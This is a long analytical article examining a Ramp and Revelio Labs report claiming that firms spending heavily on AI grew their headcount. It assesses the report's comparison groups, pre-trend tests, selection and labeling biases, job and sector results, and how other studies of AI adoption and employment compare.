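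Between months 3 and 18, the heavy adopters' path is close enough to a straight line that a steady difference in growth could produce something like it, though the slow first three months fit less well. The months before adoption can help distinguish such a difference from an effect of adoption, because a steady difference would appear there too. The software's default settings could have hidden it in the plot. They compare each pre-adoption month with the month before it, but every later month with the last month before adoption, so a steady trend looks flat until adoption and then turns upward. Kharazian and colleagues chose a setting that measures both periods from the same month, which removes this false bend.

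The light adopters also give reason to doubt that companies grow simply because they learn to use AI over time. They had used AI for slightly longer than the heavy adopters when the data ended, 14.7 months on average, but had no detectable gap. The authors respond that a company also has to spend enough, and that basic chat subscriptions don't lead to growth. That may be right, but they didn't measure what companies learned or how their work changed. A better test would compare the early months of each cohort to see whether companies that adopted in 2025, with better tools and other people's experience to draw on, pulled ahead sooner than those that adopted in 2023. This could be done without waiting for more data.

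On this evidence, "eventually" can reasonably mean that the average gap for heavy adopters was small at three months and substantial by 12 months. The evidence doesn't show that a company will eventually start to grow if it keeps paying for AI, or that it will reach a gap of 57 percent if it does so for two years.

### Which jobs grew

Heavy adopters had more workers than their comparison group in nearly every kind of job Kharazian and colleagues examined. The table shows the average effects over the same 24 months, with 95 percent ranges calculated from the standard errors.

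| Job category | Log points (standard error) | Percent | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.098 (0.027) | 10.3 | 4.6 to 16.3 |
| Administration | 0.075 (0.021) | 7.8 | 3.4 to 12.3 |
| Engineering | 0.070 (0.031) | 7.3 | 0.9 to 14.0 |
| Customer service | 0.061 (0.025) | 6.3 | 1.2 to 11.6 |
| Marketing | 0.055 (0.029) | 5.7 | −0.2 to 11.8 |
| Scientists | 0.054 (0.017) | 5.6 | 2.1 to 9.1 |
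| Finance | 0.045 (0.024) | 4.6 | −0.2 to 9.6 |
| Operations | 0.022 (0.021) | 2.2 | −1.9 to 6.5 |

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the jobs means little. For example, sales staff may not have increased more than engineers. The report describes operations as the only category in which heavy adopters did not grow. But the estimate for operations is positive, and its range includes the estimates for customer service and finance, so it would be more accurate to say that the report found no significant change there.

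Almost all the percentages in the table are lower than the 10.2 percent for total headcount, which seems odd because the categories should add up to roughly the total. Much of the gap probably comes from how the report calculates growth. Many small companies have nobody in some job categories, and zero has no logarithm, so the report adds one to each count before taking logarithms. This makes growth in small teams look smaller than it is. If a team of two grows by 10 percent, to 2.2 people in Revelio's weighted counts, the adjusted count rises from 3 to 3.2, or only 6.7 percent. For a team of eight, the same growth would appear as 8.9 percent. The percentages are therefore only approximate, and a category can rank low just because most companies have few people in it.

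The report also gives each job's share of total staff, which is a better guide to whether companies changed the kinds of work they employed people to do. Heavy adopters grew but mostly kept the same mix of jobs. The share of engineers fell by 0.55 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of 0.61. The shares in sales, administration, marketing, finance and operations also showed no significant change. Customer service's share rose by half a percentage point, but this is only weakly significant, and the share was already moving differently in the two groups before adoption. Heavy adopters did shift towards entry-level staff and away from managers.

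This is some evidence against the idea that companies buying a lot of AI were already replacing whole categories of worker. If AI coding agents or support chatbots had made many people unnecessary at these companies, engineering or customer service should have shrunk as a share of staff. The Ramp and Revelio Labs report found no strong link between how exposed to AI a type of work is thought to be and whether its headcount rose or fell, but a link would have been hard to detect with only eight broad categories. A company could replace its junior testers with AI, hire the same number of software architects, and show no change in engineering headcount.

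In its announcement, Ramp tells worried engineers that AI adopters are "hiring engineers faster, not slower". This is true of engineering headcount at heavy adopters. Light adopters employed far more engineers, and their engineering headcount was an estimated 0.4 percent below the comparison group's, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Light adopters did have 4.1 percent more staff with doctorates, which was statistically significant, and a weaker increase in scientists. But the report made 17 headcount comparisons for light adopters, so a couple of apparent effects arising by chance would not be surprising.

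### Which industries grew

The results differ much more by industry than by job. When Kharazian and colleagues repeated the analysis within six groups of sectors, they found a significant gap for heavy adopters only in Information.

| Sector group | Log points (standard error) | Percent | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 0.126 (0.058) | 13.4 | 1.2 to 27.1 |
| Professional and technical services | 0.069 (0.049) | 7.1 | −2.7 to 17.9 |
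| Health, education and public services | 0.052 (0.144) | 5.3 | −20.6 to 39.7 |
| Industry, trade, logistics and resources | −0.005 (0.044) | −0.5 | −8.7 to 8.5 |
| Consumer, administrative, property and other services | −0.012 (0.041) | −1.2 | −8.8 to 7.1 |
| Finance and insurance | −0.030 (0.080) | −3.0 | −17.0 to 13.5 |

Even for Information, where the estimate is 13.4 percent, the true figure could plausibly be close to zero or above 25 percent. Information is the only sector with a statistically significant result, but that doesn't prove it differs from the others. The gap between it and professional services is smaller than the margin of error for that gap. In health and education, the range is so wide that the estimate is close to useless.

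The five estimates outside Information average about 1 percent more staff when the more precise ones are given more weight, with a range from roughly 4 percent fewer to 6 percent more. So a gap of 10 percent looks unlikely for heavy adopters outside Information as a whole, although professional services could be an exception. Kharazian and colleagues warn against concluding that AI will never bring growth to other industries, and two years of data couldn't support that conclusion. They expect AI to spread more slowly where companies have to redesign their work or where vendors haven't yet built suitable products, but so far their data show little sign of growth from heavy adoption at manufacturers, shops or banks.

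The sector results also don't quite match the overall figure. About 64 percent of heavy adopters were in the tech-adjacent sectors, which include Information. Even if all of them were in Information, with a gap of 0.126 log points, and the rest had no gap, the average would be about 0.08, compared with the reported 0.097. The difference is well within the margins of error, and it may also arise because early adopters count for more months in the average or because some sector groups are too small to provide comparison companies for every cohort. But the overall result could easily be a few points too high, and the analysis within sectors gives a better idea of which companies it applies to, namely small software, internet and media companies, and perhaps some professional firms.

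## Did AI cause the growth, or were these companies growing anyway?

Part of the growth probably had other causes, and the Ramp-Revelio report can't show how much. Kharazian and colleagues compared heavy adopters with companies that became heavy adopters later, which removes the most obvious bias. But a company may buy AI just before it expands for some other reason, and its earlier growth wouldn't reveal that. The report's definition of a heavy adopter may also bias the comparison towards finding growth.

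### The comparison with never-adopters

Heavy adopters averaged 12.6 percent more staff than never-adopters over the two years after adoption, but they had also been growing faster beforehand. To check for earlier differences in growth, the authors set the staffing gap between the two groups to zero in the month before adoption and estimated it for each of the 11 months before that. If the groups had been growing at the same rate, those earlier gaps should be close to zero. The authors flagged every month whose 95 percent range excluded zero, and the table shows the number flagged for each comparison group.

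| Adopters and staff | Gap with never-adopters | Months flagged | Gap with not-yet adopters | Months flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, all staff | 12.6% | 8 of 11 | 10.2% | 3 of 11 |
| Heavy, entry-level | 11.5% | 0 of 11 | 12.0% | 2 of 11 |
| Light, all staff | 6.5% | 11 of 11 | −0.6% | 0 of 11 |
| Light, entry-level | 4.4% | 11 of 11 | −1.7% | 0 of 11 |

Companies that took up earlier technologies had the same head start. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (2023) used the 2019 Annual Business Survey, a US government survey, to identify companies that had adopted advanced technologies. These adopters employed more people than other companies of the same age in the same industry. The researchers then checked older records and found that the adopters had already been large, and growing faster, before AI, robotics, cloud computing and specialized software became broadly available. They therefore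 concluded that adopters are large because of selection, meaning that large, growing companies were more likely to adopt the technologies.

That survey came before ChatGPT, so it can't show how generative AI affects hiring. But it suggests that expanding companies are more likely to buy new technology of any kind. Kharazian and colleagues accept that this is true of their own sample, and they treat the 12.6 percent figure as a description of the companies that adopt AI.

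### The comparison with not-yet adopters

Comparing light adopters with not-yet adopters instead of never-adopters eliminated the 6.5 percent gap and all 11 flags. Light adopters seem to have had more staff than never-adopters only because of the kind of company that buys AI. This is good evidence that using not-yet adopters as the comparison group can remove a real bias.

It worked less well for heavy adopters, as the authors acknowledge. With a 5 percent chance of a false flag in each of 11 months, they would expect about half a flag by chance, but they found three. If the months were independent, three or more flags would turn up only about 1.5 percent of the time. But every gap is measured against the same baseline month, so an unusual baseline can shift all of them. Three flags are therefore weaker evidence of a problem than that figure suggests. A single test of all 11 months would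 account for this, but the report doesn't include one.

Other measures of headcount show the same weakness. Across the report's 17 headcount outcomes, such as engineers, sales staff and people with MBAs, the heavy adopters have 24 flags in 187 checks, compared with about nine expected by chance. The light adopters have four. Many people appear in several of these outcomes, so the totals are only a rough guide. Still, the comparison group matches the light adopters, for whom the report finds no growth, better than it matches the heavy adopters.

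The report also supports this choice with a chart in which adopters and not-yet adopters follow almost the same path in the year before adoption. But the chart combines heavy and light adopters and plots their average headcount, so large companies dominate it. Heavy adopters employed only about 5 percent of all adopters' staff, so they could have been growing much faster than their comparison group without visibly moving the line. A separate chart shows heavy adopters alone, but its scale runs from −80 to 80 log points (hundredths of a log unit), so an early difference of three or four points barely shows.

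The entry-level result is the report's strongest evidence. The gap is about 12 percent with either comparison group, and heavy adopters' entry-level headcount has no flagged months in the comparison with never-adopters. The estimate for heavy adopters in the Information sector has no flagged months either, but this is less reassuring because its standard error is more than twice as large as the one for all heavy adopters, and noisier estimates are harder to flag.

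### Why a clean test would not prove much

Even if none of the 11 pre-adoption differences were statistically significant, the estimated effect could still be quite biased. If the standard error for the gap a year before adoption was 0.022, the same as for the average effect, a true gap of 0.043 log points would go undetected about half the time. A gap that size would arise if heavy adopters outgrew the comparison group by about 0.004 log points a month until the month before adoption. At that rate, they would be 0.05 log points ahead 12 months after adoption and 0.10 ahead after 24 months, even if AI had no effect.

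That is roughly a quarter of the estimated gap at both dates. A growth difference large enough to produce the whole gap would have been obvious in the months before adoption. So a steady, faster growth rate that heavy adopters already had is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it could explain part of it.

Roth found in *Pretest with Caution* (2022) that tests for pre-trends often have little power to detect differences that matter. Roth also showed that relying on studies that pass can make the bias worse, because some pass only when chance hides the difference. Roth and Ashesh Rambachan developed a method for calculating how badly the assumption of equal growth would have to fail before a result disappeared. Kharazian and colleagues don't report such a calculation.

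The test has a more basic limit, which extra data would not fix. The method depends on how the two groups would have grown after adoption, but the test covers only the months before. If a company's prospects changed in the same month it bought AI, its earlier growth would look normal.

### Two startups that raise money a year apart

Suppose startups A and B are in the same industry, with 20 employees each, and neither is growing. A raises money from investors in January 2024, starts paying for AI in February, and hires one person a month from March. B does the same a year later. Suppose also that AI has no effect on hiring at either company.

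By January 2025, A has 31 employees and B still has 20. They had identical headcounts before A adopted AI, so nothing appears wrong with the comparison. The method compares A's growth with B's and estimates that AI raised A's headcount by 55 percent, even though A made all 11 hires because of the money.

In February 2025, B starts paying for AI and leaves the comparison group, just before it begins hiring. B's hiring therefore never reduces the estimate for A. The method then compares B with startups that will raise money and buy AI even later, and attributes B's new staff to AI as well. Adding data from more companies would repeat the error.

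The example also produces a delay like the one in the report. The gap is zero in the month of adoption and widens as people join, which looks like a learning curve, although the example involves no learning.

Funding rounds probably can't explain the whole result. About two in five heavy adopters would need to have raised money around the time they adopted AI to produce the gap at month 12. That assumes each round had the same effect as in this example and that no comparison companies raised money in the same period. Only 34 percent of all adopters had venture backing. The share is probably higher among heavy adopters, but many of those with backing would have raised their money at other times.

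Other events could have the same effect, though. A company might win a large customer, launch a successful product, or appoint a chief technology officer who wants to use AI and hire more engineers. It might also decide to expand and buy AI subscriptions for the new staff, in which case the planned hiring caused the AI spending.

Kharazian and colleagues adjust their estimates for sector but not for funding. Yet Kharazian writes in Ramp's announcement that who funded a company predicts its AI use better than its sector does, and that venture-backed companies of any kind are more likely to use AI intensively than older tech companies. The researchers made no further adjustments because the ones they tried barely improved the match in earlier growth, but that isn't a good reason to leave out funding dates. Money that arrives at the same time as the AI has no effect on earlier growth, so adjusting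 for it wouldn't improve the match, even if it explained much of the later hiring.

Ramp could test whether these companies were growing anyway by using its records of what customers buy through it. It could run the same analysis on companies that started paying for payroll software or office furniture. If heavy buyers of those also pulled 10 percent ahead of later buyers, the method would be detecting expansion rather than an effect of AI. Ramp could also match companies by how long ago they last raised money. Another approach is to compare each company with its own earlier growth trend, as Bonin and colleagues did in Denmark, where they found that adopters fell behind.

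The bias could even hide job losses. In *True or False*, Paul Roetzer, founder of the AI consultancy SmarterX, objects that fast-growing companies have always hired people, and asks whether they are hiring as many as they would have three years ago. He imagines one that adds 30 employees where it once would have added 300. If the comparison companies weren't growing, the method would count those 30 as jobs gained from AI, when AI had prevented 270 hires.

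Roetzer calls the research "basically meaningless" unless it shows whether AI caused the growth or the companies were growing anyway. This is too harsh, because comparing adopters with companies that had not yet adopted AI was an attempt to answer that question, and it seems to have removed a large bias for light adopters. But he is right that even the direction of AI's effect remains uncertain.

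### How the heavy label could create a gap

Using headcount from the month before adoption to calculate spending per employee can distort the comparison group, though it causes no obvious problem for the early adopters. The headcount for a company that hasn't adopted yet comes from just before its own, later adoption, so it includes any growth in the meantime. If the company grew quickly, its spending per employee will be lower, and it may end up in the light group. The heavy comparison group would then contain too many companies that grew slowly.

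For example, suppose four companies each have 20 employees in January 2024, and each pays $400 a month for AI once it adopts. Two adopt in February 2024, at $20 per employee, which makes them heavy adopters. Over the following year, one of them doubles in size and the other doesn't grow. The remaining two adopt in February 2025. By then, one of them has also doubled and the other still has 20 employees.

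The company that stayed at 20 spends $20 per employee when it adopts, so it is also a heavy adopter. The company that doubled spends only $10 per employee. Suppose that makes it a light adopter. The early adopters are then compared only with the company that didn't grow. They would appear to pull ahead by about 41 percent, even though the two pairs of companies grew by the same amount.

This problem wouldn't arise if companies increased their AI spending in proportion to their staff. But the average light adopter has seven times as many employees as the average heavy adopter, which suggests that spending rises more slowly than headcount. The test for pre-trends would largely miss the problem, because growth before the early companies adopt affects how both groups are labeled, while later growth affects only the labels of companies that haven't yet adopted.

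The problem would also push the estimate for light adopters down, since their comparison group would gain the fast growers that the heavy group lost. That fits the results, since switching the comparison group from never-adopters to not-yet adopters lowered the light estimate by about 7 percentage points and the heavy estimate by only about 2. One would expect a better comparison group to lower the heavy estimate more, because heavy adopters had been growing faster than light adopters before adoption.

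Another explanation may be that future heavy adopters grow slowly for years and then speed up shortly before they buy AI, similar to the funding example. The published figures can't show how much either problem matters, but Ramp and Revelio Labs could easily check the labeling. They could pool all adopters instead of splitting them by spending, or measure every company's size in the same month when choosing which ones to compare.

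Early AI spending can also be a sign that a company's product is selling. A startup that sells an AI tool pays for more API tokens as customers arrive, then hires people to serve them. Demand for its product would have caused both the high early AI spending per employee and the later hiring. Measuring spending in the first three months limits the influence of later growth, but it can't remove the influence of growth that a company already expects.

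### Missing companies, small teams and the gap at two years

The report counts only companies that meet its minimums for staff and spending, so a company that shrinks from six people to four drops out of the estimates. This could matter quite a lot because heavy adopters average 27 employees. By month 24, the data include only adopters that kept spending and kept enough staff.

The comparison group also leaves out companies that fail early, which makes the adopters' growth look smaller by comparison. To count as a future heavy adopter, a company has to survive until it adopts AI and then pay for it for three months. Both groups therefore lose failing companies, and it is unclear which group looks better as a result, because the report doesn't give the number of adopters that dropped out.

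Adding one to each count before taking logarithms also means that a few first hires can have a large influence on the average for particular jobs and entry-level staff. A company that hires its first salesperson counts the same as one that goes from 9 salespeople to 19. The estimate for total headcount doesn't have this problem, since every company in the data has at least five people.

The 57 percent gap at month 24 is the hardest result to attribute to AI. For a company of 27 people, it implies about 15 extra employees, who would cost about $1.9 million a year at the heavy adopters' average salary. The average heavy adopter's AI spending starts at about $11,000 a year for a company of that size. Kharazian notes that spending per employee rises after the first three months, but even a tenfold increase would bring the total to only about $110,000 a year.

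The companies in the 24-month estimate had all adopted AI by November 2023, before coding agents were in wide use, and it is hard to believe that a few hundred dollars' worth of AI a month made the typical one grow by half. New investment is a more ordinary explanation for a startup that adds $1.9 million to its payroll in two years. Still, if AI helped a small team launch a product a year early, the sales might pay for many new salaries.

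### Criticism, replies and advice

Economists seem to have published little detailed criticism of the design, and the 30 June paper appears to be the only version so far. Some well-informed readers have accepted the result without discussing selection. Noah Smith, an economics writer whom the paper thanks for feedback, wrote in a Labor Day post on Noahpinion that research on whole industries is mixed but company-level evidence is "clearer", and cited the report as that evidence. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, describes the 10 percent figure as an effect driven by the highest spenders.

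NetChoice defends the authors by arguing that they are open about selection and built their whole method around it. Both points are true, but that doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to Herrera, Kharazian replies that many of the companies were already growing fast but grew even faster after adopting AI. This answers the objection that they simply continued on the same path, but something other than AI could still have sped them up. For example, a startup that has just raised money also grows faster than before.

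The Ramp and Revelio Labs report is mostly careful in its wording, but its conclusion takes for granted that some way of using AI generates growth. The authors write that they don't yet know which "operational practices generate that growth", and they call for research into how later adopters can replicate the results.

The advice to young people to pick the employer that uses AI can be sound even if AI didn't cause the growth, as long as AI use predicts it. The most useful comparison for this purpose is with companies that never adopted AI, although the authors trust it least. Companies that paid for AI, whether lightly or heavily, tended to have more staff later than companies that never did. But the advice is to choose the AI user from two "otherwise similar firms". If the two employers are alike in funding, industry and recent growth, AI use is a much weaker predictor, because differences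 in those factors probably explain a good part of the staffing gap. For light adopters, the gap disappeared once the authors compared them with more similar companies.

The advice to business owners to "keep at it" has little support even if AI does cause the growth. Light adopters had used AI for slightly longer than heavy adopters, with no detectable gain in staff. If the estimates are causal, they support spending more on AI per employee, not just using it for longer.

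Companies that start using AI heavily now may also have a different experience from those that started in 2023 or 2024. The economist Jed Kolko points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026) that early adopters often use a technology differently from later ones, and benefit from it in different ways.

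## Why would a company that buys AI hire more people?

If AI caused some of the growth at heavy adopters, the most likely reason is that it made their products cheaper or better. The companies would then have sold more and needed more people in total, even though each sale took less work. Kharazian and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no data on prices, output or sales. But they report which jobs and industries grew, and those results fit some explanations better than others.

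### Displacement, scale and new tasks

Economists often treat a job as a set of tasks, some of which a machine or program might take over. In a 2019 article, Acemoglu and Restrepo used this approach to separate three effects of automation. First, it displaces workers from some tasks. Second, it lowers costs, so a company can charge less, sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Economists call this the productivity or scale effect. Third, new technology can create tasks that people do better than machines, such as checking an AI system's work. Employment rises only if the second and third effects together outweigh the first.

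A company that buys AI doesn't always hire more people. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers, fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. Automation reduces labor's share of output even when employment rises, according to the NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. So a company could employ more people after automating and still pay a smaller share of its income in wages.

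Whether the scale effect is large enough depends mostly on customers. Suppose labor makes up 80 percent of a company's costs, and AI cuts the labor needed for each unit of output by 20 percent. The cost of a unit then falls by 16 percent, and the company lowers its price by 16 percent too. The price elasticity of demand, e, is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If e stays constant, the change in employment is:

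> Employment after AI ÷ employment before = 0.80 × 0.84^(−e)

| Elasticity | Change in output | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +9% | −13% |
| 1 | +19% | −5% |
| 1.28 | +25% | 0 |
| 2 | +42% | +13% |

The same AI tool can therefore add or remove 13 percent of the jobs, depending on how customers respond to the lower price. The number of jobs stays the same at a demand elasticity of 1.28 rather than 1 because the price falls by only 16 percent, while the labor needed for each unit falls by 20 percent.

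This example assumes that AI is free and that the company passes the whole saving on to customers through a lower price. Ignoring the cost of AI makes little difference here, since heavy adopters initially spent about $400 a year per employee on it, or 0.3 percent of their average salary. The second assumption matters a lot, because if the company passes on only half the saving, its price falls by 8 percent and employment falls by more than 5 percent, even with an elasticity of 2. The company might spend the extra profit on expansion, or its owners might keep it.

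Some press coverage treated the Ramp-Revelio result as proof that the scale effect dominates. PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* calls the result empirical evidence for the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. It quotes OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, who said that when prices fall, "if demand is elastic, people might buy more". Elastic demand does lead people to buy more, but that isn't enough to raise employment. Economists call demand elastic when the elasticity is above 1, and at 1.1 the company in the example would still lose 3 percent of its jobs.

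In the same example, output would have to rise by 38 percent for employment to rise by 10.2 percent. A 57 percent rise in employment, the size of the estimated gap at two years, would require output to almost double.

A single company also faces more elastic demand than its whole industry does, because it can win customers from its rivals. If those rivals later buy the same AI and cut their own prices, much of the advantage disappears.

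### Why exposed jobs don't always shrink

The scale effect applies to a whole company, and some of its jobs can shrink while others grow. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, tried to measure both. They used Revelio's data to find employees at listed companies whose résumés described building AI systems, then compared each use of AI with the tasks of every occupation at the same company. They counted a task as exposed if its description closely resembled the AI's use.

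They found that the average exposure of an occupation's tasks to AI and the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks have opposite effects on demand for workers. A customer service chatbot can handle part of nearly everything a service agent does, so the company needs fewer agents. Software that files expense reports takes over just one of a salesperson's tasks. If that saves four hours a week, the salesperson can spend them with customers, and the company may have more reason to employ salespeople.

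An occupation's share of its company's employment fell by about 14.5 percent over five years when average exposure was one standard deviation higher, and rose by about 7.5 percent when concentration was one standard deviation higher. Most exposure scores don't measure concentration, which may be one reason Kharazian and colleagues found no clear link between a job's exposure and its growth.

Hampole and colleagues also found that AI adoption raised companies' revenue, profits and employment. Fast-growing companies might have adopted more AI anyway, so the researchers compared companies that had traditionally recruited from different universities. When a university began to produce more AI graduates, companies that had long hired there could adopt AI more cheaply, whatever their own prospects. The growth from AI adoption roughly offset the losses in exposed jobs. Food preparation jobs had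 little exposure but still lost ground, because restaurants and similar employers adopted less AI and grew more slowly.

This is better evidence for a scale effect than anything in the Ramp-Revelio report, but it concerns a different kind of AI and company. The data end in 2023, so they mostly predate generative AI, and they cover listed companies that built their own AI systems. Hampole and colleagues expect the same forces to operate with generative AI, but they couldn't test that.

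### The companies that cut freelancers

Ramp's own records also contain evidence of displacement. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied companies that were hiring freelancers through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT appeared. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the platforms' share of all spending fell from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from nothing to 2.85 percent.

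Those totals could have changed for unrelated reasons, so Stevens grouped companies by how much of their spending went to freelancers in the second quarter of 2022. By late 2025, the companies that had relied most on freelancers had cut the freelance share of their spending by about 15 percentage points relative to those that had relied least, and had raised the AI share by 0.8 points. Stevens estimates that they spent about three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelancers. (Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about five cents, which fits his claim of a 20- to 25-fold saving better than three cents.) For the next most reliant group, the estimate was 30 cents, and Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

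The direction of this result is more believable than the exchange rate. Companies that had just commissioned a big freelance project in spring 2022 would rank as heavily reliant on freelancers, and their spending would drop when the project ended, with or without AI. Stevens acknowledges a possible problem of this kind, since the most reliant companies had spent significantly more on freelancers in late 2021 than in early 2022. He also couldn't see what companies spent on running AI in-house, including on any engineers they hired to do it.

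A company's headcount can rise even as it replaces freelancers with AI, because freelancers aren't on its staff. Suppose a company pays freelance designers $100,000 a year. It drops them, spends $3,000 on AI and hires one designer for $70,000, who uses the AI to do the same work. The Ramp-Revelio report would count this as growth because headcount rose by one, even though the company now spends $30,000 less a year on workers.

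Less than 1 percent of these companies' spending went to freelance platforms even in 2021, so this kind of switch probably explains little of the 10.2 percent. Both findings could also be true if companies use the money they save to expand, or if they need new employees to set up and maintain their AI systems. Stevens mentions the second possibility and says that his results don't imply a fall in total demand for labor.

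### Why hiring might come later

The Ramp-Revelio report suggests that companies first have to learn how to use AI, and a field experiment supports that part of its explanation. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) gave some of 515 high-growth startups information about how other companies had reorganized their work around AI. Those startups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the control group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. So finding good uses for AI seems to be an obstacle that information can reduce.

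Reorganization may take longer than learning. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue that new technologies pay off slowly because companies first have to redesign their processes, train their workers and develop new products. This work takes time and money, but companies don't record the results as assets, so they look less productive than they are at first and more productive than they are once the investment pays off. After electricity arrived, factories took a generation to work out new layouts that made good use of it.

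The J-curve describes measured productivity, though, and doesn't by itself explain a delay in hiring. If two people at a 20-person company spend six months building AI into its work, the company produces less in the meantime and might hire early to make up for it. Hiring is delayed only if the company also waits for extra sales before it takes on more staff.

There is some evidence that employment also follows a J-curve. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys of US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Those that used AI lost productivity and shed workers at first. Over four years, however, greater AI use was associated with 0.8 percent employment growth, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. This result covers only businesses that survived, and industrial AI, unlike a chatbot, can require new machinery.

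In the Ramp-Revelio report, employment at heavy adopters was slow to grow but did not dip. McElheran and colleagues found that young firms coped better than old ones, so perhaps small startups have few established routines to disrupt. But that would also make reorganization a less convincing explanation for their slow start.

Explanations based on delay are also hard to disprove, because a lack of gains can always mean that the gains are still to come. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no meaningful productivity gains from AI and suggests that one reason may be that companies are slow to adjust their headcount after workers become more efficient. Syverson (2026), a co-author of the J-curve paper, found mixed results when comparing AI adoption across US sectors with those sectors' contributions to productivity growth. Both findings are consistent with either an early stage of the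 J-curve or AI having had little effect so far.

### Does AI lower fixed costs for small companies?

In Ramp's announcement, Kharazian guesses that AI lets small companies do work that used to require several new employees. A small firm may not have a finance or engineering team. If AI makes it cheaper to build software, handle paperwork, analyze data or support customers, the firm can try new lines of business and hire people as those businesses grow.

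A company that buys AI could hire more people even if AI reduces the staff needed for each project. Suppose a new product would bring in $450,000 a year before staff costs and would need four people at $125,000 each. The company would lose $50,000 a year, so it doesn't start the project. If AI lets three people do the work, staff costs fall to $375,000 and the project becomes profitable, so the company hires three people instead of none.

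The report's definition of heavy adoption favors small companies, so the small size of heavy adopters isn't independent evidence for this guess, though it seems to fit. A better test would be whether the smallest heavy adopters pulled furthest ahead of other companies in headcount, but the report doesn't give estimates by size.

The results by job give little sign that companies used AI instead of hiring in software, administration and customer support. If they had, those jobs should have become a smaller share of the staff. Their shares hardly changed, and customer support's may even have risen. Companies might have expanded enough to need more workers in every job, but a startup that had just raised money would also hire across the board.

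Lower fixed costs don't easily explain the industry results. Small retailers and manufacturers have paperwork and customers too, so they should also benefit, but the report found clear growth only in Information. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found a similar split among some of the largest US companies, which already have finance and engineering teams. AI use went with higher headcount at tech firms but not elsewhere. The kind of business therefore seems to matter more than its size.

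Kharazian and colleagues offer another explanation for the Information result, which fits the pattern across industries better. Software companies can use AI to produce their main product faster or more cheaply, which makes it worthwhile to expand the whole company, including sales and support. But the results by job limit how much labor AI can have saved. Engineers were about 29 percent of staff at heavy adopters. If AI had cut the engineering needed for each unit of output by 20 percent and left other jobs alone, their share would have fallen by more than 4 percentage points. The estimated fall was 0.55 points, with a 95 percent range that excludes a fall of more than about 1.8 points.

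AI may have saved only a little engineering time on average, or similar amounts of time in every job. Engineers may also have used the time they saved to build more features for the same customers. Or the companies may have grown for other reasons and hired their usual mix of people.

The startup experiment is the most direct evidence on Kharazian's guess, and it supports only half of it. The startups that learned more about using AI were 18 percent more likely to acquire paying customers, and their revenue grew, as he would expect. But their demand for labor did not change, and they wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment than the control group. They may hire later, but so far AI seems to have helped them grow without adding staff.

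In their conclusion, Kharazian and colleagues call the mechanism "unresolved" and list possibilities including faster product development, automated customer support and new lines of business. They could narrow the list with the Ramp records they already have, which they can use to distinguish coding agents from other AI products. If cheaper software explains the growth, companies that spent mostly on coding agents should have grown more than those that spent as much per employee on other AI tools.

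## Do other studies of companies that adopted AI find the same?

Most other studies do not find the same. A survey of euro-area firms did find a similar pattern, in which firms that used AI heavily hired more but AI users in general did not differ from other firms. Studies of payroll or hiring records, however, found that adopters grew more slowly than expected, hired fewer junior programmers, or did not change. None of these studies sorted companies by how much they spent on AI or looked mainly at startups, so their results don't directly contradict the Ramp-Revelio report. The result hardest to reconcile with the report comes from Denmark, where small firms that adopted AI fell behind.

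### Small Danish firms that adopted AI in 2023

Bonin and colleagues, economists at Denmark's central bank, used an official survey of companies' technology to identify firms that first reported using AI in 2023. They could do this because Statistics Denmark kept asking the survey's AI questions after Eurostat dropped them in 2022. The researchers compared these firms with others in the same industry that reported no AI use, and measured employment with a monthly register of every wage payment in the country, up to late 2025.

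Adopters were larger and had more staff in exposed occupations, so the researchers didn't compare the two groups' growth directly. They fitted a trend to each firm's employment in 2021 and 2022, extended it forward, and measured how far the firm strayed from it. With employment in logarithms, their estimate is:

> Gap = (adopters' employment − adopters' own trend) − (non-adopters' employment − non-adopters' own trend)

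After two years, adopters were about 6 percent below trend relative to non-adopters, and by late 2025 they were about 11 percent below. The entire shortfall came from adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent staff, which ended about 15 percent below trend. Larger adopters stayed on trend, and wages did not change in response to adoption.

Adopters fell behind because they hired less, not because more people left. The number of workers with less than two years at the firm fell about 24 percent below trend. Employment in the most exposed occupations ended about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations, and the fall was sharper among young graduates. Larger adopters also moved away from exposed occupations, but they offset this by adding workers in other jobs.

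Employment can fall below trend while still growing. In *Prompting Change* (2026), a set of slides the same economists presented in June, it rises at both adopters and non-adopters. So the result depends on whether adopters would have kept up their pace of 2021 and 2022, when many firms were recovering from the pandemic. A slowdown that hit all firms equally would cancel out, because non-adopters are also measured against their own trends. But if future adopters had expanded unusually fast in those two years and then returned to a normal pace, they would have fallen below trend with or without AI, and the gap would have widened steadily, as it did.

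Before 2023, the two groups followed their trends almost identically. This is weak reassurance, because a line fitted to those months will stay close to them whatever happens next. The estimated fall also depends on the method. In June, the economists put it at about 8 percent over two years, or about 14 percent when they reweighted non-adopters to match adopters' earlier size, wage bill, hours and pay.

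The monthly wage records are a strength, though. When Bonin and colleagues repeated the analysis with annual company accounts, which most studies of adoption use, the range, from about 8 percent below trend to 5 percent above, was too wide to detect the fall.

They say in a footnote that they don't claim AI caused the slower employment growth, since a firm's AI use and its staffing probably both follow from one strategy. For example, an owner might buy AI because they have decided to stop adding office staff. The paper's cover summary is less careful and says that adopters "reduced employment growth by 11 per cent".

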